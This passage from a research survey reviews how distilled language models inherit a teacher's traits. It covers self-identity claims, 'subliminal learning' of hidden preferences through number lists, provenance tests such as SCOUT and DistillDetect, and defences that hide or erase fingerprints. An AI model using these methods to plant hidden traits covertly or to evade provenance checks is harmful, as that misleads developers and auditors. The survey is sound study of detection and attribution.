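The imitation was only partial, though. In 35 of the 36 runs, the classifier still found more of the actual writer than of the imitated model in the student's writing. A perfect imitation might also have passed on the imitated model's name. One piece of evidence against this is that the prompts with three examples did not increase claims to be the imitated model, even though they shifted the teachers' style by 21.2 points, compared with 6.2 for the prompts with a name.

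The 17.7 points probably overstate what the students learned from the writer. Two of the students, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, had strong identities before training, and human answers weakened these more than AI-written answers did. A GPT-OSS student trained on GPT-4o's answers could therefore name GPT more often than the human-data control partly because it had kept more of its original tendency to do so.

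DeepSeek-V3.1 was again an exception. When Gemini imitated Claude by name, DeepSeek's claims to be Claude rose 28.4 points relative to its claims to be Gemini. With only three students, it is hard to know how common such exceptions are. Most runs used a single random seed, although two more seeds of the strongest imitation gave a similar result. The experiments measured only how the students answered when asked what they are, which doesn't show that they hold any belief about it.

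### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Besides style and names, which are visible in text, a student can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. This is called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask the student to name its favourite animal.

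In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student, and trained the student on numbers the teacher generated. Before training, the student named cats in 3.1% of its answers. This rate was 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no special instructions, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love cats.

The student may learn the subject without learning the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, also trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite in 65% of answers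 if their teacher loved it and in 3% if their teacher hated it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a teacher's lists of numbers can pass on its preference for an animal. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's features in roughly the same direction for every input, including lists of numbers. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. A student that learns to choose the same numbers ends up with a similar shift in its own features, which also affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, nearly all the effect on the student disappeared.

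### Why a shared starting point helps

A short calculation, simplified from the theory in these studies, shows why a student might learn a trait from unrelated outputs. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. For some unrelated input, let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference, at a learning rate of η, its weights change by

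step = η JᵀJΔ.

Multiplying this step by Δ, weight by weight, and adding up the products shows whether the student has moved in the same direction as the teacher:

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖².

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student in the opposite direction, whatever the input.

Suppose a teacher and student start with the same two weights, and training raises the teacher's by 3 and 1. If the output for an unrelated input is the first weight minus the second, the teacher's output is now 2 higher than the student's. One training step toward the teacher's output, at a learning rate of 0.1, changes the student's weights by 0.2 and −0.2. The second weight moves the wrong way, but multiplying each of the teacher's changes by the student's and adding the results gives 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. If the two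 had started from different weights, that difference would also affect the gap between their outputs, and closing the gap could move the student in any direction.

Li, Ying and colleagues tested this on small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs for images of random noise. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher classified 75.16% of real digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit. With different starting weights, the student got 9.52% right, about the same as guessing.

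The calculation covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed similar digit networks through their whole training, with 100 different seeds. The direction that improved the copying also improved digit recognition on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between the two directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small shared part from each update, accuracy on digits fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. This suggests that the shared part, added up over many steps, had produced nearly all of the transfer.

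In language models, the teacher's and student's starting points don't have to match as closely. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, taught animal preferences to small teacher models from the Pythia and OLMo families, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They counted a student as a success if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

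| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among successes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer thus doesn't require the teacher and student to start from the same weights, but it is much more common and much stronger when they do. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability. Some transfer may occur between these models because separately trained language models learn partly similar features, as their high CKA scores suggest, whereas two small digit networks with different random weights may have much less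 in common.

Students that shared a starting point with the teacher no longer had a consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from the numbers it generated. In those experiments, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A rival who receives only text from a commercial model doesn't have these probabilities, so can't distil it this way.

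### What blocks the transfer

The order of the numbers matters in some models. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier researchers destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced each number with one drawn at random, based only on how often the teacher used the drawn number to start a reply. Pythia models kept 40% to 92% of the effect, but OLMo models kept only 5% to 36%. Shuffling would therefore probably not protect every student.

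A more selective method is to exclude certain tokens from training. Amjith and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues looked for the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens, and that leaving these out removed most of the transfer. But a developer needs to know how teachers with other traits would have continued the same text to find these positions.

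Transfer also depends on the kind of prompt. When Li, Ying and colleagues had the cat-loving teacher answer medical questions instead of continuing lists of numbers, the share of students' answers that named cats fell from 90.8% to 34.3%. Small datasets may also prevent transfer. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) points out that most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples.

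Subliminal learning can still occur when all the weights are updated, though this seems to increase the amount of data the student needs. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and they concluded that it was a side effect of LoRA. Later experiments adjusted the learning rate for each rank and used up to a million examples, and the trait then passed to the student at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo also observed the transfer with full fine-tuning.

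"Liminal training" discourages the student from departing from its original outputs early in training, then gradually relaxes the restriction. Its inventors reported in 2025 that it suppressed the transfer in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, it only delayed the learning, and final accuracy was 49.0% with it and 55.3% without it.

A test can also miss a trait that the student has picked up if the test's opening instruction differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Each training example opened with an instruction identifying the model as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same instruction, up to 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. With Qwen's usual instruction, 0.9% did.

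### Several traces in one student

A student can pick up one of its teacher's traits without picking up another. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, a large instruction-tuned Qwen model in Zhong's experiments identified itself as Claude in 40.3% of its replies, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But it did not adopt Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China. In all five answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, while Sonnet 4 described Taiwan's status as contested.

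A single answer from a distilled model can mix sentences typical of the teacher with sentences typical of the original student. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, examined models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning models as they solved new mathematics and science problems. For each sentence a distilled model wrote, they compared its probability under the teacher with its probability under the student before distillation. Sentences that were much more likely under the teacher were most common near the start of an answer, where the models analysed the question and planned. Other sentences were more typical of the original student, or about equally likely under both. The method works only when the teacher is already known.

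A distilled student can therefore carry several separable traces of its teacher in its grammar, the name it gives itself, a hidden preference and the way it starts a problem. A test that finds none of the teacher's grammar doesn't rule out the other traces, and a developer who trains the student to give its own name may leave the teacher's grammar in place.

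## Whether a distilled trace outlasts later training

A developer may train a distilled student further before releasing it, and other people may train it again afterwards. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote that further fine-tuning, among other things, could obscure a teacher's grammatical signature, but they tested only students that had received no training after distillation.

A teacher's signature seems to survive preference training and reinforcement learning quite well, but supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred answers from a second teacher can replace it. Preference training teaches the student to favour one of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to imitate a given text, as distillation does.

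### How SCOUT works

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCOUT, a test for students whose training history is unknown. It needs only the text of the answers that the student and each candidate teacher give to the same prompts, usually 200.

Like the template test from Wadhwa and colleagues, SCOUT counts part-of-speech sequences. It counts sequences of three to five labels, including punctuation and formatting marks, in the first 2,000 characters of each answer. The average counts for a candidate form its profile. Many of the distinctive patterns come from habits a reader could spot. Qwen-3-8B often writes "let me try", Llama-3.3-70B uses headings such as "Step 1", and GPT-OSS-120B omits words, as in "Need third".

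SCOUT then drops patterns that all the candidates use about equally. For each pattern, it divides the standard deviation of the candidates' rates by their average. If a pattern makes up 0.9%, 1.0% and 1.1% of three candidates' sequences, the result is 0.08. If another pattern's rates are 0.1%, 0.1% and 1.0%, the result is 1.06, so that pattern is much more useful for telling the candidates apart. SCOUT discards the 15% of patterns with the lowest values.

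The distance between an answer and a profile is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their counts. A candidate may be close to the student only because its writing is close to everyone's, so SCOUT compares the student's distance with those of the other candidates:

score = (student's distance − average distance of the other candidates) / spread of the other candidates' distances.

The spread is the standard deviation. Here is an invented example with three candidates and one prompt:

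| Candidate | Student's distance | Other candidates' distances | Their average | Their spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.8 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | +0.5 |

The student is slightly closer to B than to A, but so are the other candidates. Its closeness to A is more unusual, so A has the lowest score and SCOUT picks A. With many prompts, SCOUT subtracts a separate average for each prompt and uses one spread per candidate. The gap between the two lowest scores, here 0.8, measures how clear the result is. If the gap falls below a threshold set on other students, the tester names no teacher.

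Jang and colleagues first tested SCOUT on small students straight after distillation. It identified the teachers of 18 of the 19 students trained on maths answers and 15 of the 19 trained on conversations. When the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates, SCOUT never attributed a student to the wrong teacher.

### Twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1

The main test started from two public students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek built these students, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, on Qwen2.5-Math base models. Jang and colleagues collected 12 models that other groups had made by training the two students further. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning without any new answers from R1, including one trained through self-play in games. The other two were trained on R1's answers again, Light-R1-7B-DS to imitate more of them and R1-Distill-7B-ThinkPO to prefer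 them to other answers.

SCOUT chose among ten candidates on four sets of prompts, two of maths problems and two of general conversation. On every set, it picked R1 for all 12 descendants and both their parents, and something else for both undistilled base models. With only five prompts, it was right about an average of 10.7 of the 12 descendants on one maths set and 11.7 on one conversation set.

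The maths results depend less on how many common patterns SCOUT drops. On both maths sets, it recognised all 12 descendants whether it dropped none of the patterns, half of them or a share in between. On the conversation set OASST1, it recognised all 12 when it dropped 10% or 15%, five when it dropped 5%, and only one when it dropped none or 25%. Jang and colleagues used 15% in all their main experiments and describe the range from 10% to 15% as stable, but on OASST1 SCOUT misses most descendants at the nearest settings tested outside that range.

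There is little evidence on false matches. SCOUT had to choose a candidate in this test, so a base model counted as not matching R1 if SCOUT chose any of the nine candidates other than R1. A harder control would be a reasoning model trained to write long solutions through reinforcement learning alone, since it might resemble R1 without having learned from it. The 12 descendants also come from only two parents and one teacher, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent successes.

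### When the earlier checkpoint is missing

DistillDetect, a test from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compares the student with an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the same model. It measures each version's loss on a candidate teacher's answers and calculates

score = earlier checkpoint's loss − student's loss.

Suppose the student's loss on candidate X's answers fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between the two versions, while its loss on Y's fell from 0.8 to 0.7. The student predicts Y's answers better, but it has improved more on X's, so X is more likely to be the teacher.

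In Rawat and colleagues' own experiments, this comparison identified the teachers of all 19 small students. Using the student's loss alone gave the wrong teacher for every student of two of the three teachers. One small model's teacher was already recognisable after the model had trained on 32 answers, whichever of the three teachers had written them.

The subtraction works only if the earlier checkpoint comes from before distillation. If it comes from afterwards, both versions already have the teacher's habits and most of the signal cancels. Jang and colleagues showed this on the 12 descendants of R1:

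| Test | Maths (OpenMathInstruct) | Maths (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Template classifier from Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, checkpoint from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, checkpoint from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

DistillDetect gives a clearer signal than SCOUT on maths when it uses the checkpoint from before distillation. It favoured R1 on 94.1% of individual OpenMathInstruct prompts, compared with 70.8% for SCOUT. But an outsider may not have that checkpoint, or may not know which of several published versions it is.

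A checkpoint with no trace of the teacher can still be unsuitable for comparison. Rawat and colleagues distilled GPT-OSS-120B into a Llama model that already followed instructions. DistillDetect identified the teacher every time when the earlier version used for comparison also followed instructions, and never when it was a plain base model. The test also relied on the teacher's reasoning. For seven public students of R1, it was always right with R1's full reasoning and always wrong with only the final answers, which are all that some commercial models output.

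### Thirteen training histories

Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when a trace appears. Jang and colleagues followed 13 such histories, with five different teachers:

| Teacher | Students | Training after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo 3 (two sizes), Skywork-OR1 32B, AceReason 14B | Reinforcement learning, preceded by preference training for OLMo 3 |
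| GPT-4o | OLMo 2 (three sizes), OLMoE | Preference training, then reinforcement learning |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Sky-T1 (two sizes) | Preference training for the larger; reinforcement learning and more QwQ answers for the smaller |
| GLM-4.6 | DeepDive (two sizes) | Reinforcement learning |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Merlinite 7B | Reinforcement learning |

The margin for each checkpoint is the average SCOUT score of the other 12 candidates minus the true teacher's score. The margin rose at distillation in all 13 histories, and at all 21 later checkpoints it was still higher than before distillation. Both sets of maths prompts gave the same result.

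This is good evidence that the trace lasts, but a raised margin doesn't guarantee a correct identification, because the margin compares the teacher with an average and another candidate could still have a better score. A trace can also fade considerably and still leave the margin above its starting point. The margin was larger than in the distilled parent for seven of the 12 descendants of R1 on one maths set, but for only three on the other. Later training therefore weakened the trace in many of them without removing it.

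Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in blanks over several passes instead of from left to right. Its makers trained it on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its margins towards both teachers rose. Both margins stayed above their starting levels in four later versions. At least two of those versions had further supervised fine-tuning, so this kind of training doesn't always remove a teacher's signature.

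### A second teacher can replace the first

Jang and colleagues then tested what happens when a student is trained on a second teacher's answers. They started with 18 students, one for each combination of three base models, three teachers and two sets of maths prompts. They trained a copy of each student on 800 answers from each of the other two teachers, giving 36 students with a second teacher. As a control, they trained another copy of each of the 18 on 800 more answers from its original teacher. They tested each student on prompts from the maths set it had not trained on.

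| Progress through the second round | Students attributed to the second teacher |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16 of 36 |
| 10% | 29 of 36 |
| 15% | 33 of 36 |
| 25% and later | 36 of 36 |

A quarter of the way through the round, a student has trained on 200 answers if training goes through them once, and on more if it repeats them. None of the 18 control students switched, so the new teacher's text caused the switch rather than further supervised training in general.

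The first teacher's signature might still have been there, hidden by a stronger one. To check, the researchers ran a second experiment with 18 students and 1,000 answers from the new teacher, then removed the new teacher from the candidate list, which left SCOUT three teachers to choose from. SCOUT identified the first teacher for all 18 students after 2% of the second round, for 15 after 5%, and for six at the end, the number expected from guessing.

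By the end of the second experiment, the other tests had also switched to the new teacher. The template classifier identified it for all 18 students, and DistillDetect did so for 14, even with a checkpoint from before the first distillation. But the harder check with the new teacher removed was used only on SCOUT, so it is unclear whether DistillDetect could still have found the first teacher.

Changing teachers also changed the students' accuracy on two standard maths tests. Median accuracy rose by 14.3 percentage points on each test when the second teacher's students had been at least as accurate as the first's, and fell by 10.5 and 13.6 points when they had been less accurate.

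These students had learned their first teacher's style from about 1,000 answers, so it isn't very surprising that a similar number from another teacher could replace it. The experiment doesn't show how many answers it would take to replace a style learned from hundreds of thousands.

### Why imitation might overwrite style

One hypothesis is that training a student to imitate a new writer replaces its old habits with that writer's, while reinforcement learning tends to leave a habit unchanged if it doesn't affect the reward.

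Suppose a student of R1 writes eight solutions to a maths problem, all beginning with "Alright, so", and three are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training subtracts the average reward, 3/8, so each correct solution counts for 0.625 and each wrong one for −0.375. A positive number makes the words in a solution more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. All eight solutions share the opening words, so the total effect on those words is

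3 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = 0.

If the student instead imitates a teacher that always begins with "Step 1", every example makes "Alright, so" less likely. Preference training may leave a habit alone if both answers in each pair have it, but could change the habit if the preferred answers come from a model with a different style.

This example is simplified. A habit such as checking each step could make correct answers more common, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen that habit. The effects also cancel only if all eight solutions share the habit, which is less likely deep into a long answer.

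*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that learning from a teacher is largely learning its style. It compared a student with its pretrained base on mathematical text and found that later training had changed the student's predictions about four times as much for style-related words as for mathematical ones. Feedback from a teacher was similarly skewed toward style-related words, by a factor of 3.5. But the comparison with the base covers all of the student's training after pretraining, so it can't separate the effect of imitation from that of rewards.

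Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, studied teachers whose text carries a watermark, a planted fingerprint in the form of a statistical pattern in word choice that depends on a secret key. Students trained on this text pick up some of the pattern. To detect it, the owner checks whether a suspect's writing resembles the teacher's writing under the real key more than the teacher's writing under decoy keys. In a trial with 1,200 students, this test identified 79% of students with the type of watermark that was easiest to detect and 45% with the hardest, at a false-match rate of 0.1%.

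Reinforcement learning did not prevent detection of the watermark. Further training on unmarked text made it harder to detect in the student's writing, but it remained easy to detect in the weights. To explore why, Chang and colleagues shifted a student's weights directly. A small shift in the direction specific to the watermark destroyed the signal, but the signal survived much larger shifts in the direction of ordinary maths training.

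A natural signature might likewise persist in the weights after a second teacher has changed the student's writing. Jang and colleagues examined only the students' outputs, so they did not rule this out.

No published experiment has tested the hypothesis directly. The models that kept their signatures and the ones that lost them differed in size, in the amount of distillation and in many other ways. A fair test would give identical copies of one student the same number of updates. One copy would learn from rewards, another would imitate a second teacher, and a third would imitate its own best answers. If only the copy that imitated the second teacher lost the signature, the new style would be the cause.

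### Close relatives and incomplete lists

SCOUT's result depends heavily on which candidates the tester includes. Jang and colleagues separately tested seven public students of R1. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT picked R1 for all seven. When they added the other six students to each list, it picked R1 for only one. Presumably it chose another student for the rest, since models that learned from the same teacher write similarly. Every other text-only test also dropped to one of seven, while DistillDetect, which used a checkpoint from before distillation, still got six right.

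A result that identifies only R1's family would not show which model supplied the training answers, because a developer could have collected them from another model in that family.

Some candidate teachers may also have been distilled from one another. Rawat and colleagues applied DistillDetect to QwQ-32B, using its preview version as the earlier checkpoint, and R1 ranked as the most likely teacher. When they tested R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. They call these results preliminary, partly because real models may have had several teachers at several stages.

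The true teacher may be missing from the list of candidates. SCOUT made no errors on such lists when the students were fresh from distillation, but nobody has tested it on incomplete lists after heavy further training. It is also hard to set the threshold for naming no teacher. Rawat and colleagues chose one that gave the right decision in 85.5% of cases for students they had made themselves, but in 53.6% for public models.

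Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, point out that ranking a list of candidates also doesn't give the probability of a false accusation. They trained 50 comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then checked which group a suspect resembled. At an estimated false-match rate of 2%, the test identified every distilled suspect. But the test assumes that the suspect had the same training as the comparison models. To use it on a student with later training, the tester would have to give all 100 comparison models the same later training, and an outsider seldom knows what that was.

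## Removing a fingerprint as a defence

Outsiders seldom know how a student network was trained, but its owner does and may want to keep the teacher secret. The owner can hide the teacher's trace from a particular test, remove it from the network, or prevent the student from inheriting it.

The owner of the pet classifier could hide the trace by altering each photo slightly before the network receives it. This might stop a tester's specially made images from working, but anyone with access to the weights could still confirm that the frozen layers are exact copies of MobileNetV2's. To remove the trace, the owner has to change the copied layers until they are no more similar to the teacher's than an unrelated network's layers would be.

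*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for machine unlearning, in which developers try to make a trained model forget specific information, such as hazardous biological knowledge. It derives separate limits on how much of that information remains in a language model's outputs and in its internal features. The part of the model that turns features into words can keep the information out of the outputs by itself, even while the features still contain it.

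A network trained from random weights inherits nothing from a teacher's weights, but this is the most expensive option, and it isn't feasible for someone with as few photos as the pet classifier's developer. Even so, the 2022 test sometimes identified a teacher for models that never had one, and a new network can pick up traces of another model if its training data contains that model's answers.

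| Option | Where the trace is afterwards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide it from a test | Still in the weights | Some accuracy, and another test may find it |
| Remove it | Weakened or gone, depending on how the copied layers change | Retraining those layers |
| Never inherit it | Never in the weights, if the training data contains no teacher's answers | Far more data and computing |

### Two defences on 21 students

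Chen and colleagues tested one defence that hides the trace and one that changes the network. They used 21 students trained on CIFAR-10 and seven candidate teachers, so random guessing would identify the right teacher for about three students.

The hiding defence randomly crops each incoming image to 85% of its area and enlarges the result to the original size. An ordinary photo remains recognisable, but the process disturbs the exact pixel values that a synthetic image depends on. The defence reduced correct identifications from 21 to 13, but it also lowered the students' average accuracy on their own task from 77.5% to 72.3%.

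The other defence adapts an idea that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018. It retrains all of the student's layers and rewards features that differ from the teacher's. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, training minimises

classification loss − λ × distance between the student's and teacher's features,

where λ is one millionth. This cut correct identifications to seven, and accuracy rose slightly, to 79.1%.

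A tester might respond by making the fingerprinting pairs from shallower layers, which retraining often changes less. The table gives the number of correct identifications among the 21 students.

| Layers used to make the pairs | No defence | Cropping | Moving the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last copied block | 21 | 13 | 7 |
| Second-last block | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Third-last block | 15 | 10 | 5 |

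The shallower pairs didn't help. They were worse even against undefended students, and cropping prevented between a third and nearly half of the identifications at every depth.

Seven correct answers out of 21 may still reflect a trace of the teacher. If the results were independent guesses, seven or more would be correct about 2% of the time, and five or more about 17% of the time. But the students come from only seven teachers, so the results aren't independent, and even seven correct answers are weak evidence that a trace remains. They are equally weak evidence that the trace was erased, because the comparison uses only one kind of test.

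The experiment also lacks an important control. Chen and colleagues point out that the second defence retrains every parameter, so it may act like ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone could explain the higher accuracy, and perhaps much of the fall in identifications. Testing this would require 21 more students with every layer retrained in the same way but without the reward for distance.

Full retraining doesn't always move the features far. In 2018, Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial to build a classifier of ants and bees, then attacked it with images that imitated its teacher's features. The attack worked 88.0% of the time when the copied layers were frozen and 87.4% when training updated them all. They attribute the small difference to short training at a low learning rate.

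A large distance between the student's features and the teacher's also doesn't guarantee that the fingerprint is gone. For example, if all the student's features are doubled and the weights of the layer that receives them are halved, the features are now far from the teacher's. But the student labels every photo as before, and the two images in a fingerprinting pair still have nearly the same features.

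Cropping has a different weakness: a tester can prepare for it. Wang and colleagues noted that an attacker facing a similar defence, which randomly drops pixels, can include the same randomness when making the images. Chen and colleagues suggest matching features at several layers at once, which would take much more computing, but they didn't try it.

### Does erasure have to make a student worse?

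There is a simple argument that removing a fingerprint also harms the student's performance. The student performs well because it keeps its teacher's features, and those are the features a fingerprint test detects.

The results from the 21 students already count against this argument, because the retrained students were both harder to trace and slightly more accurate. Even if full retraining explains the gain in accuracy, a student can evidently become harder to trace to its teacher without getting worse.

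A student does not always need to keep its teacher's features, which can also serve as a starting point for training to improve on. Wang and colleagues' flower recogniser, for instance, performed poorly with its copied layers frozen but was very accurate after they retrained every layer. Their defence, which pushes a student's features away from its teacher's, raised an iris recogniser's accuracy from 88.27% to 91.0%. It lowered a face recogniser's accuracy from 98.55% to 95.69%, possibly because the teacher had already learned faces and there was little to gain by changing its features. Keeping the features can be the better choice, as it was when Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty on feature change.

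The amount of data probably matters too. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photos, enough for a student to learn new features of its own. The pet classifier's developer has only 2,000, so that student may depend on the features it copied from its teacher.

The fingerprint test also uses the features differently from the student. The student, a pet classifier, needs features that separate cats from dogs in ordinary photos. The test relies on the teacher giving almost the same features to a photo and a patch of coloured noise, which doesn't help in recognising pets. A student could in principle lose many of these matches and keep everything it needs. The cropping defence lowered accuracy, but it left all the copied weights in place, so the drop can't have come from losing the teacher's features.

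Finally, a student needs good features, but not necessarily this teacher's. Developers can build a CIFAR-10 student on any of the seven teachers, whose features differ enough for the test to tell them apart. Moving from one good set of features to another may take extra computing time without reducing accuracy. Wang and colleagues' defence took two hours for the face recogniser, compared with several minutes for ordinary training. The argument is best read as a warning to owners with little data or computing power, who may have no easy way to replace the features they remove.

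There is some evidence that fingerprints in language models can survive deliberate removal. Tang and colleagues tested TrFP, their test of how features move from layer to layer, against an opponent who knows exactly how it works but not which prompts the owner will use. They optimised two models to evade the test on prompts the opponent chose. Similarity to the source fell almost to −1, the lowest possible score, on those prompts, but stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout on the owner's private prompts. Stronger optimisation lowered the private score only a little further and increasingly damaged the models' performance.

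These models lost performance but kept the fingerprint, so the trial can't show how much performance a model would lose if the fingerprint were erased. It does show that defeating a known set of prompts is much easier than removing what the test measures. TrFP's inventors ran the trial themselves, on only two models, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks still need to be studied.

A score near −1 could also expose the opponent. Unrelated models averaged 0.25 on TrFP, so a model that scores −1 looks as though somebody has trained it against the test.

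The argument about usefulness doesn't apply to planted fingerprints, because a model's abilities don't depend on them. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, purpose-built methods can suppress these fingerprints or remove them through training, in at least one case while preserving the model's abilities.

### What proof of erasure would require

If a test identifies the wrong teacher, the owner learns only that this test failed. Unlearning researchers face the same difficulty, and some have adopted a stricter standard. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) applied several unlearning methods to an image classifier to make it forget one class. They also trained ten classifiers from scratch without that class, then used CKA to measure how closely each unlearned classifier's features resembled those of the ten on images of the forgotten class.

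| Classifier | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes | Average CKA with the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| After SCRUB | 0% | 98.98% | 0.517 |
| After SSD | 0% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| After Amnesiac | 0% | 97.87% | 0.087 |
| An eleventh trained without the class | 0% | 98.74% | 0.800 |

All three methods succeeded when judged by the classifier's answers. But after SCRUB, the classifier's features were even less like those of a network that had never seen the class than they were before. Amnesiac changed the features enormously, but didn't make them match those of such a network. Moving the features as far as possible is therefore the wrong goal for an owner who wants to erase a teacher's traces, because the result may not resemble any normal model.

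To show that the pet classifier no longer carries MobileNetV2's trace, the owner would need a comparison group of equally accurate pet classifiers that come from other teachers. The treated classifier's similarity to MobileNetV2 should fall within the group's range, whether the tester compares labels, features or weights. Ten comparison models would reveal a large difference but couldn't establish a low rate of false matches, because even with no trace left, the treated classifier would score higher than all ten about one time in 11.

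A suppressed trace might also return with further training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a suppressed ability can. The researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate the outputs of a model trained only on English. The two models' outputs became almost identical. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the one that had already been trained on Korean learned it much faster. A network with fresh random weights that had imitated the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The first model's weights had therefore kept something of the Korean, even though its outputs almost matched those of the English-only model.

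A comparable check for fingerprints would be to give the treated student and the comparison students the same further training and see whether the treated student moves back towards its old teacher. None of the fingerprint studies cited here reports such a check.

Lee and colleagues also tried partly resetting the network. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained without the unwanted data, and producing it took 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining did. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a teacher's fingerprint, but the result suggests that removing one thoroughly could take nearly as much computing as starting again.

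If the models' weights are available, a tester can calculate how surprising a resemblance would be between unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption that two models began with separate random weights. If so, the order of neurons in one is unrelated to the order in the other, and shuffling the neurons in one shouldn't systematically make the pair less similar. If the original pair is more similar than all of 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/100. A faster calculation can give much smaller values. Among 21 models of the same design, the test recognised all 69 related pairs, including one whose training had continued for about 750 billion tokens.

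A small p-value is strong evidence that two models share ancestry, but a large one doesn't prove that the fingerprint was erased, because reordering a copied model's neurons can defeat this test. A second test from Zhu and colleagues matches up the neurons first, and it still worked after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. Both tests classify a distilled student with its own starting weights as independent, so neither can show that a developer didn't train on a teacher's answers.

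Later tests may look for traces that the owner never thought to remove. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which a model saw its training data. Language models tend to memorise recent examples better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should not predict the later examples better than the earlier ones, but a descendant may still do so. The tester therefore checks whether the suspect model's predictions improve on examples from later in the original training. The test gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models.

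This test needs a record of the training order, which few outsiders have, but its prompts don't need to stay secret. The trace it uses has no obvious connection with synthetic images or with the path of features through the layers, so an owner who had defeated the tests based on those could easily fail this one.

Yong and colleagues label a treated model "no signature" when it falls within the range of their comparison models, but they warn that this doesn't prove the model has forgotten completely.

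### Whether the owner should be able to hide it

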